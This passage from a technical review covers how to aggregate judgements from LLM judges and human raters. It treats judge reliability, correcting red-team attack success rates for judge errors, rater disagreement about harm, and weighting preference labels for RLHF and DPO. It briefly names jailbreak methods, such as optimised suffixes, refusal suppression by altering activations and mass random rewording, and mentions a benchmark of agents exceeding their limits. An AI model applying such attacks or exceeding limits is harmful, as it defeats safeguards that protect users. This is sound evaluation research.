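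However, *q*ᵢ measures what the panel prefers, which the model does not tie to the truth. If a disclaimer reassures every judge under every condition, the verdict gets a low risk score. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share a bias. A developer can use the scores to choose verdicts for experts to correct, but still needs experts to check a random sample of the low-risk verdicts to estimate how many are wrong.

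### Stable judges and correct judges

Psychometric audits measure how reliably a judge's scores distinguish good responses from bad ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* defines reliability as the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. By convention, a reliability of 0.7 is acceptable. The audit also requires the spread of quality within each grade to change by less than 10% when the prompt is reworded. None of the seven judges tested met both standards on every criterion.

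Judges of images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, among the highest in the study, but their scores barely correlated with human scores. For judges of text, the correlation with human scores was 0.2 to 0.5. The image judges ranked images consistently, but apparently by something other than what people meant by quality.

Whole panels show the same pattern. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, 17 small LLM judges rated 1,600 summaries with a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for eight people. Most of that gap comes from panel size, since 17 people as consistent as those eight would reach about 0.93. The two panels' quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 between the three human experts and the seven largest judges, so some of the disagreement came from weaker raters on both sides.

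People and LLM judges also differed on what was hard to rate. The study measured how far the ratings of each summary differed from the predictions of a many-facet Rasch model, and counted ratings as hard when that difference was above the panel's own median. On consistency with the source, 75% of ratings were hard for the LLM judges and 51% for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Agreement within an LLM panel is therefore a poor guide to whether people would find a summary easy to rate.

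Sunkavalli compared repeated judgments with trusted scores. One or two scores per essay were enough for a judge to reach a self-consistency of 0.80, but further repetition did not correct the judge's bias. Judges with nearly the same correlation with human scores (0.47 to 0.56) differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On three of four essay sets with two trained human raters, even the best judge differed more from the human scores than the two raters did from each other.

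Shifting each judge's scores by a constant estimated from 10 human-scored essays reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167. Using 30 essays reduced it to 162, and using 100 reduced it to 160. The shift corrects a judge's severity but not its disagreements about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

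The correction also stops being valid when the judge changes. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores on the same essays by 133 points, which a school could have mistaken for a decline in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays to detect.

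## Labelling safety evaluations and grading red-team attacks

Even if a judge's version never changes, it can make different errors on different chatbots' responses, so two equally safe chatbots can appear to differ in safety. Raters also disagree about what counts as harmful, and some of that disagreement isn't error.

### From transcript to attack success rate

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it misbehaves. A red team typically starts from a list of goals, such as getting a chatbot to help set up a phishing website, and rewords the request for each goal to get past the chatbot's safeguards. Raters, usually LLM judges or smaller classifiers, then read the transcripts and label each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attempts they label successes.

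Many published attack success rates give the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once, which depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 392 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another, but sampled 392 responses per goal for the first and only one for the second. They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the model set to respond more randomly than usual. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model, although with a different judge.

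A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *K* attempts as 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ, where *f* is the chance of a false alarm on each attempt. With *f* = 1% and 392 attempts, a chatbot that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on 98% of goals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured false alarms among responses produced by five attack methods on four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and found that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. One of the attacks sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal before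 counting the goal as reached.

Four other judges were right little more than half the time on a balanced sample of these responses. That probably understates their accuracy on ordinary transcripts, because the sample leaves out every response that StrongREJECT had passed, most of which were plain refusals or irrelevant text. Keeping only the 41 behaviours easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but an evaluation limited to those would miss harms that are hard to recognise.

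### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose each attack gets one attempt, and let the true rate be the share of responses that are really harmful. The judge flags some of these and also some harmless ones, so on average

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right on 80% of each system's responses, yet the expected observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

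| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected observed rate | 46% | 60% |

A developer would wrongly conclude that B is less safe, because the judge raises more false alarms on B's responses and misses more of A's harmful ones. These errors can even reverse the order. If A's true rate were 55% and B's 45%, the observed rates would be 49% and 57%. Judges' error rates differ between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made this error with other models.

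Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For both systems this is 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. The denominator is also the quantity used to identify spammers. It is zero for a judge whose labels do not depend on the response, so no correction is possible for such a judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the two error rates from a set of items with trusted labels. For a fair comparison, the developer needs such a set for each system and each attack method.

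The correction removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the developer has 500 responses from A, plus trusted labels for another 200 responses, half of them harmful. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the observed rate and 6.0 points for the corrected rate. Part of the increase comes from dividing by 0.60, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

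*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful). The result equals sensitivity × true rate, so it omits harmful responses that the judge missed. This correction would give 38% for A and 45% for B, and the two systems would still appear to differ.

A judge that misses most failures makes the failure rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer-transaction agents and found that the judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge catches 20% of failures and never raises a false alarm, an observed rate of 2% means a true rate of 10%. When the judge flags nothing, the corrected rate is also zero, even though failures may be present. If 10 of 100 transcripts contain failures, the judge has an 11% chance of flagging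 none of them.

When harm is rare, the formula can also give a negative answer, which happens whenever the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its usual false-alarm rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits they were given, restricts the estimate to between 0 and 100%. It applies the correction only to runs in which a program has not already verified a violation. Suppose the program finds violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 30% of the others. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the corrected violation rate is 23%, compared with 37% uncorrected. ScopeBench reports the program's count and the uncorrected rate as its main results and the corrected rate as a check on them.

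Fitting Dawid and Skene's model separately to each system's responses could in principle replace the trusted labels, but only if the judges made errors independently, which LLM judges seldom do.

### Eight evaluators on the same responses

A judge's sensitivity is undefined until someone decides what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which used attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let their classifier or judge determine what was harmful.

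Wan and colleagues then ran eight evaluators on the same set of responses. They sent 520 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from 2023 and 2024, using an attack that adds an optimised suffix to each request. By human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3. Six evaluators also gave the two models success rates within a percentage point of each other, but the other two ranked the models' robustness in opposite orders. The table compares these two evaluators with the human labels, using counts derived from the published figures.

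| | HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 | HarmBench classifier, Llama-3 | OpenAI Moderation, Llama-2 | OpenAI Moderation, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes found | 17 of 22 | 10 of 26 | 7 of 22 | 6 of 26 |
| False alarms | 6 of 498 | 0 of 494 | 11 of 498 | 34 of 494 |
| Observed rate | 4.4% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look more robust because it missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on that model, 14 of which were misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look less robust mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Given the sample sizes and the number of comparisons, the first difference could be due to chance, but the second is probably real.

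The human labels all come from one person, the first author, so they cannot be used to measure how much careful people would disagree. Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth. Under the labelling rule they settled on after a pilot, a response that gives steps for weapons or hacking counts as harmful even if the steps would not work, but fake news counts only if it is plausible enough to do harm. Llama-3 answered one fake-news request with a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other evaluators treated it as parody.

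The measured success rate also depends on the cut-off. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on one judge's five-point scale as successes, the rate was 4.6%. When they counted only 5s, it was 1.3%. Large differences between attacks remained under all these choices, however. A second attack, which suppresses refusals by altering the model's internal activations, succeeded far more often than the suffix according to every evaluator.

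### How often raters disagree about safety

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five LLM raters label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of raters disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses, even when both models came from the same developer.

Raters disagree more about subtler harms. For *DisaBench* (2026), Kim, Tanase and Mallon collected 525 responses to prompts about disability, and two of four raters with disabilities labelled each one. Average kappa was 0.31, and the raters disagreed on 27.2% of responses. For responses that might express pity, kappa was only 0.09. A fifth rater settled the 143 disputes and labelled 57 of them harmful, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%. The rate would have been 12.8% if all the disputed responses had counted as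 harmless, and 40% if all had counted as harmful.

Many projects leave out disputed responses. *ForeSight* (2026) trains a system to predict harm using only responses on which three judges agree. That may suit training, but it would distort an estimate of the harm rate. In one set of 550 responses from Qwen3-8B, nine received three "harmful" votes, 37 received two and 46 received one. The harm rate is 1.9% among the unanimous responses. Across all 550, it is 8.4% by majority vote and 16.7% if one vote is enough.

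Rankings of models are often more stable than their attack success rates. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same 15,822 responses. They put the overall attack success rate at 53.6% and 50.0% respectively, but ranked the tested models almost identically. Two LLM judges could share a bias, but in *UniSAFE* (2026) people ranked the models in the same order as the three judges did. The rankings in *DisaBench* did not depend on how the fifth rater settled the disputes. A developer can therefore often trust a ranking when the gaps between models are large, but not necessarily when they are small.

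### Unclear rules, missing knowledge and different values

Dawid and Skene's model treats every disagreement as someone's mistake. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) looked at 39 responses on which the majority of three people disagreed with the majority of five LLM judges about harm. It attributed 24 of these disagreements to borderline severity, 10 to cultural context and only 5 to real errors by the judges.

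Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to tell whether disagreement comes from a split population or a few careless raters. The DICES dataset has enough ratings to study such disagreement closely. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe responses. The dataset includes every rating, each rater's age, gender and ethnicity, and a safety expert's label for each conversation.

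Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES rater's labels. One rule might be that a response is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They compared these rules with rules fitted to the expert's labels and found several reasons for disagreement. Some raters had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot answered safely. Others thought the chatbot should object to a hateful remark rather than dodge it, and the instructions did not cover this case. A developer could reduce both kinds of disagreement by writing clearer instructions.

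Clearer instructions don't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to apply them. In *DisaBench*, a chatbot told a blind user to touch the hot pan to check whether an egg was done. A rater might miss the danger without imagining how that user would follow the advice. Wan and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own labelling. A programmer can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges also have gaps, recognising violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

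Even informed raters with clear instructions would sometimes disagree, because people weigh harms differently. In one DICES conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds warmly and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A model that assumes one true category can estimate the majority's view, but it will classify the other view as error. Such disagreements can't always be separated from those caused by vague rules, since, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

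### How a consensus model can discount an informed minority

*STAR* (2024) compared raters of red-team dialogues about hate speech and stereotypes. Raters from the group under attack judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for other raters. Suppose that the extra 15 points are real harms that outsiders miss, that raters make no other mistakes, and that a panel of ten includes three raters from the group under attack.

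| Responses | Number | Three informed raters | Seven other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 30 | harmful | harmful |
| Subtly harmful | 15 | harmful | harmless |
| Harmless | 55 | harmless | harmless |

Under Dawid and Skene's model, the middle row could be either 45 false alarms by the three informed raters or 105 misses by the other seven. The first explanation fits better, so the model estimates that the seven are perfect and that the three have a specificity of 55/70 = 79%. It assigns the subtly harmful responses zero probability of being harmful and estimates a harm rate of 30% instead of 45%.

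As with rater C and the disclaimers, the labels would look the same if the three raters were oversensitive. Deciding who is right requires outside evidence, such as whether someone who followed the advice would get hurt. People from the affected group do not always see more harm. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Asian people, but higher ones to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

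Few studies have directly tested consensus models on safety labels. The tests of CARE included two safety tasks but assumed one correct answer per item. Benchmarks still commonly decide labels by vote. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) labels a response unsafe if two of three judges do, and *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses the majority label from seven judges, whose overall kappa is about 0.23.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether MACE could find spammers in DICES without removing people who merely disagreed. The DICES project had flagged 19 of its 123 raters for poor work. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE's estimate of their competence and removed the lowest. They also tried average kappa and CrowdTruth, a score that allows for ambiguous items. MACE and kappa identified the flagged raters best when they removed only 2%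 to 4% of the pool. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters, because more and more of the people removed simply had unusual opinions.

Most of the flagged raters gave labels much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. The second finding is partly circular, because DICES had flagged raters for giving every conversation the same label, as well as for working suspiciously fast. The test also concerns removing raters rather than weighting their labels, and it does not measure the accuracy of MACE's consensus labels.

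### Inferring a distribution of labels

A model can instead give each item its own mix of legitimate labels. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov, 2019) assumes that a rater draws an opinion from the item's distribution, then reports it with some error. Let *q* be the share of people who would honestly call a response harmful. In the paper's example, 210 raters each report their opinion correctly 80% of the time, and 110 of them say "harmful".

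Suppose 110 raters label a response harmful and 100 label it harmless, and each rater is right 80% of the time. Under a model with one true category, the ten extra "harmful" votes multiply the odds of harm by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The response is then almost certainly harmful, and all 100 raters who labelled it harmless were wrong. If opinions can differ, the expected share of "harmful" labels is 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of raters who actually consider the response harmful. Setting this equal to 110/210 gives *q* = 0.54. This is the same correction as for attack success rates, applied to the raters of a single response.

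The calculation depends on knowing how often raters misreport their opinions. If they never did, the same votes would give *q* = 0.52. The analyst cannot separate error from difference of opinion using ratings of disputed items alone, and so also needs items on which informed people agree. Even then, the estimate of *q* would be very rough with only three ratings per response.

Fedorova and colleagues compared both versions of Dawid and Skene's model on seven datasets. The version with one true category was more accurate on four datasets, and the version that allows for opinion was more accurate on the other three. The opinion version had lower log loss on six, because it less often gave a high probability to a wrong label. On adult content, the closest of the seven to a safety task, the opinion version raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.5% and cut log loss from 1.35 to 0.51. Both measures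 assume that each item has a correct label, so they do not directly show whether the estimated distributions match what people think.

Another approach is to estimate separate labels for different groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a successor to DICES for AI-generated images, with 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters. The differences between groups were modest. When raters scored how harmful an image was to them personally, a random woman gave a higher score than a random man 55% of the time, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater 57% of the time.

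Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed DICES, DIVE and six other datasets with multilevel models, which estimate several sources of variation at once:

rating = average + rater's harshness + item's severity + group's harshness + error.

Adding a term for the rater's cultural region improved the fit on six of the eight datasets, but on average it explained only about 5% of the variation between raters, so most of the variation is among individuals rather than regions. The model gives a group the same shift on every item, so it cannot represent a group that is stricter about religion but more relaxed about violence. In a separate analysis of individual items, Saakyan and colleagues estimated that raters chosen without regard to culture would label roughly 10% of items as safe even though people with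 particular cultural values consider them unsafe.

If individuals differ more than groups, a model might do better to predict each rater's labels. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) did this using raters' past labels, demographics and survey answers. Demographics guessed from the survey answers worked about as well as the real ones, which suggests that demographics themselves add little. Asking raters about their experiences and views may be more useful than sorting them by age or ethnicity.

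### One rule for a release decision

A developer must eventually decide whether to release a chatbot, and needs a rule for turning a distribution of opinions into that decision. Such a rule can restore a single true category for each response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that, where a policy exists, an attack should count as successful if an expert would find that the response violates the policy. Raters can then be wrong about whether a response is a violation, and a consensus model can estimate their error rates, but no model of the raters can settle whether the policy is a good one.

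Developers can also write a rule that uses the distribution. Suppose 15 of 25 raters in one group call a response harmful, while only seven of the other 75 do. The response passes a majority vote, with 22% against it, but fails a rule that blocks anything most members of any group consider harmful. Oesterling and colleagues propose a similar method, which adds rules fitted to minority groups' labels to those fitted to the majority's. The added rules can only increase the number of responses counted as unsafe, so a developer who adopts them should also expect more refusals of acceptable requests.

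Such a rule also needs many raters per group. Suppose each rater, whatever their group, has a one-in-five chance of calling an acceptable response harmful. Most raters in a group of nine would call it harmful only 2% of the time, but with 12 such groups, the chance that this happens in at least one is 21%.

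## Aggregating preference labels for training

Developers also use people's judgements to train chatbots. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a network called a reward model to predict these choices by scoring responses, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the choices. Both methods usually treat the chosen response as the better one, regardless of who chose it.

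### From choices to scores

Most of these methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and originally ranked competitors in sports. It gives each response *i* a score *s*ᵢ, so that

Pr(*i* preferred to *j*) = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*ᵢ + e^*s*ⱼ) = logit⁻¹(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. If their scores differ by 2.2, the higher-scoring response wins 90% of the time. In RLHF, the reward model computes the scores from the text. In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it since training began.

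The formula contains nothing about the rater. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out, it assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a reliability *η*ₖ for each rater *k*, the probability that the rater's choice matches the true preference. If *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability that *i* beats *j*, then in their model, Crowd-BT,

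Pr(rater *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = *η*ₖ*P* + (1 − *η*ₖ)(1 − *P*).

A rater with *η* = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model. A spammer has *η* = 0.5, and an adversary who always reverses the preference has *η* = 0. Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives

2 × Pr(rater *k* prefers *i* to *j*) − 1 = (2*η*ₖ − 1)(2*P* − 1),

which has the same form as the equation that links two raters' agreement to their accuracies.

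### Why a close pair looks like an unreliable rater

Suppose a careful rater, with *η* = 1, compares two responses of nearly equal quality, for which *P* is 60%. A careless rater, with *η* = 0.625, compares a good response with a poor one, for which *P* is 90%. The product on the right-hand side is 0.2 in both cases, from 1 × 0.2 in the first and 0.25 × 0.8 in the second. Both raters therefore pick the better response 60% of the time. Two careful raters would disagree on the first pair 48% of the time, and so would two careless raters on the second.

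Closeness in score thus has the same role as difficulty in GLAD. Another common version of the model multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater, so the log-odds of choosing the better response are *β*ₖ × (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ). This matches GLAD's formula exactly, with *β*ₖ as the rater's ability and the size of the gap as the inverse difficulty. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares models of this kind with Crowd-BT.

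The two versions differ on easy pairs. If *P* rises to 99%, the careless rater in Crowd-BT is still right only 62% of the time, because that rater errs on easy pairs as well as hard ones. A rater whose *β* gives the same 60% on the first pair would be right 70% of the time, and almost always if the gap were large enough. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who don't read the responses, and the multiplier suits raters who read them but miss small differences. Chen and colleagues also object that models describing raters only by their noise level cannot distinguish a spammer from an adversary.

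The analyst needs more of the raters' choices to tell whether a disagreement comes from a close pair or an unreliable rater. A pair is close if careful raters also split on it, and a rater is unreliable if they often go against clear preferences on other pairs. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) combines the Bradley–Terry and Dawid–Skene models to estimate both how close pairs are and how reliable raters are.

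### Learning from one label per pair

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 100 simulated objects and 100 raters. They drew 400 pairs of objects and collected ten labels for each pair. The table gives the share of all object pairs that each method put in the right order.

| Raters' average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with five trusted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
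| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 14% | 12% | 88% |

Crowd-BT initially treats every rater as perfect. When most raters are adversarial, it converges to a ranking that is nearly the reverse of the correct one. Checking each rater against five pairs with known answers was enough to prevent this.

In a simulation with 4,000 labels, Crowd-BT ordered 79% of the object pairs correctly when 200 pairs got 20 labels each, 89% when 400 pairs got ten each, and 96% when 4,000 pairs got one each. One label per pair was enough because each object appeared in about 80 comparisons. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, a rater who prefers Z to X is probably wrong, even if nobody else compared those two. The simulation was easier than real labeling, though, because each rater was as accurate on close pairs as on clear ones.

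The gain was smaller on real data. In a test where 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly and Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley–Terry gave 66.9%.

Preference data for chatbots usually lack this overlap. Each pair of responses belongs to its own prompt, and neither response appears in another pair. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports that few public datasets have several labels per pair and that many do not record which rater gave which label. If each pair has one label and its own score gap, Crowd-BT can fit the data perfectly either by treating every rater as infallible and every chosen response as far better than the rejected one, or by treating every rater as an adversary and every chosen response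 as far worse. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity.

A reward model can help assess a rater's reliability because it learns from similar pairs. The developer can compare the rater's choices with the predictions of a reward model trained on the other raters' choices, much as CROWDLAB uses a classifier. This requires a record of who gave each label, and it cannot detect a preference for long responses if all the raters share it. A developer could also have several people label a small random share of the pairs to estimate each rater's reliability, which would cost much less than relabelling everything.

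### Weighting pairs by the raters' reliability

Huang and colleagues used two datasets that do have several labels per pair. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 people. The second, part of HelpSteer2, contains 11,824 pairs but does not identify the raters. Huang and colleagues therefore treated the first label on every pair as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on up to six.

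Their method, RGPO, fits Dawid and Skene's model by EM with three categories: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It drops every pair whose most likely category is a tie. Each rater's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of a correct label in their confusion matrix. RGPO then computes the share *p* of votes for the first response, leaving out ties and weighting each vote by the rater's reliability, and turns it into a weight for the pair:

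agreement = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

weight = ½ × [1 + tanh(agreement)].

This weight multiplies the pair's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one pair 0.64 and a three-to-two pair 0.51. The correction is mild, because even an evenly split pair would keep a weight of 0.5. Using the agreement itself as the weight would give a three-to-two pair only 3% of the weight of a unanimous one. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the method did no better than ordinary DPO.

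They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024, using ordinary and RGPO versions of DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The ordinary versions gave every rater an equal vote. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for length. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary version first, then for RGPO.

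| Method | Llama, MultiPref | Qwen, MultiPref | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 49.1% | 30.3% | 49.1% |
| DPO | 35.6%, 38.3% | 50.8%, 52.0% | 28.8%, 31.8% | 44.3%, 46.4% |
| SimPO | 60.5%, 63.3% | 73.1%, 80.1% | 28.6%, 40.3% | 31.0%, 38.5% |
| IPO | 42.0%, 42.9% | 54.6%, 55.8% | 38.7%, 38.8% | 47.6%, 48.2% |

RGPO won all 12 comparisons, and 10 of 12 on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. Most gains were below three percentage points. The largest came with SimPO, which had performed very poorly on HelpSteer2. By the measure in the table, Qwen scored lower after training on HelpSteer2 than before it, with or without RGPO.

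Most of the benefit came from the estimated labels. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the weights alone raised the win rate from 35.6% to 35.8%, the estimated labels alone raised it to 37.5%, and the two together raised it to 38.3%. The model classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under an equal vote, so RGPO may have helped mainly by discarding close pairs. Dropping the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence raised the win rate less, to 36.1%.

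Huang and colleagues say their reliability scores account for difficulty, so a rater who happened to get many ambiguous pairs is not penalised. Dawid and Skene's model accounts for difficulty only through the tie category, so a careful rater who got many pairs in which one response was only slightly better will look unreliable. The lowest scores in MultiPref also belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, and a hierarchical prior would have helped with their scores.

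The method assumes that every pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical summary of varied opinions rather than an objectively correct answer, but that interpretation doesn't change the calculation. If most raters prefer detailed answers, someone who consistently prefers short ones still gets a low reliability score.

The weights do not remove this assumption. Whatever a pair's weight, its DPO loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so a lower weight on a three-to-two pair makes the chatbot learn from it more slowly but still pushes it towards total confidence in the winner. Training on the vote shares would instead push the gap towards log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same three-to-two split.

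### Noise removed or a population changed

A rater may also have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. That figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, which one researcher judged equivalent.

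Filtering out inconsistent raters appears to have flipped the majority's harm label on about 11% of prompts, though they report 18.6%. They divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five raters from each half and from the whole pool, and compared the majority labels. In the appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% appears to combine both groups, 28 out of roughly 150 prompts, but only the first 17 changes came from filtering out inconsistent raters.

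Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency as the variation in the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variation in the same rater's scores for randomly chosen prompts. This is different from whether a rater gives the same prompt the same score twice. Suppose one prompt asks how phishing scams work and another asks for a ready-made phishing email. Rater A scores both 90, while rater B scores the first 20 and the second 90. B's scores vary more within the theme, which raises B's measured inconsistency, although B may have drawn a distinction that A ignored.

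B's average is also lower: 55, compared with 90 for A. Raters like these would produce the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found, in which the consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Random clicking could also explain part of the gap, since it pulls a high average towards the middle of the scale. The scores alone do not show how much of the gap comes from careless raters and how much from people who make more exceptions.

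The filter therefore changed the mix of opinions, whether or not it also removed noise. It did not clearly single out a demographic group, because age, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. A developer could find out what the filter removes by showing raters the same prompts again. If B again answers 20 and 90, B has a stable opinion, and removing B changes whose judgement the chatbot learns. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Developers must still decide whether to filter, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that they often justify such decisions only partly or not at all.

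### Checking and paying raters

Repeated pairs can also show whether a rater is paying attention. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a rater considers some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. The usual check compares the rater's choices with an expert's, but this reveals little when people are divided over which response is better. If 70% of people prefer the first response, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to do so, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who picks at random.

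Suppose a rater gives the same answer to a repeated pair 95% of the time when paying attention and 50% of the time when answering at random. If the rater attends to 80% of pairs, estimating that share with a standard error of 10 percentage points would take about 60 repeated pairs, compared with about 3,800 expert checks. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater on three of four real preference datasets. Far fewer were enough on the fourth, where most preferences were clear.

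Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Twenty repeats would be enough to identify a rater who chooses at random, but not to reliably distinguish a rater who attends to 80% of pairs from one who attends to 95%. No number of repeats would catch a rater who always picks the longer response, or an adversary who always picks the worse one, because both are perfectly consistent.

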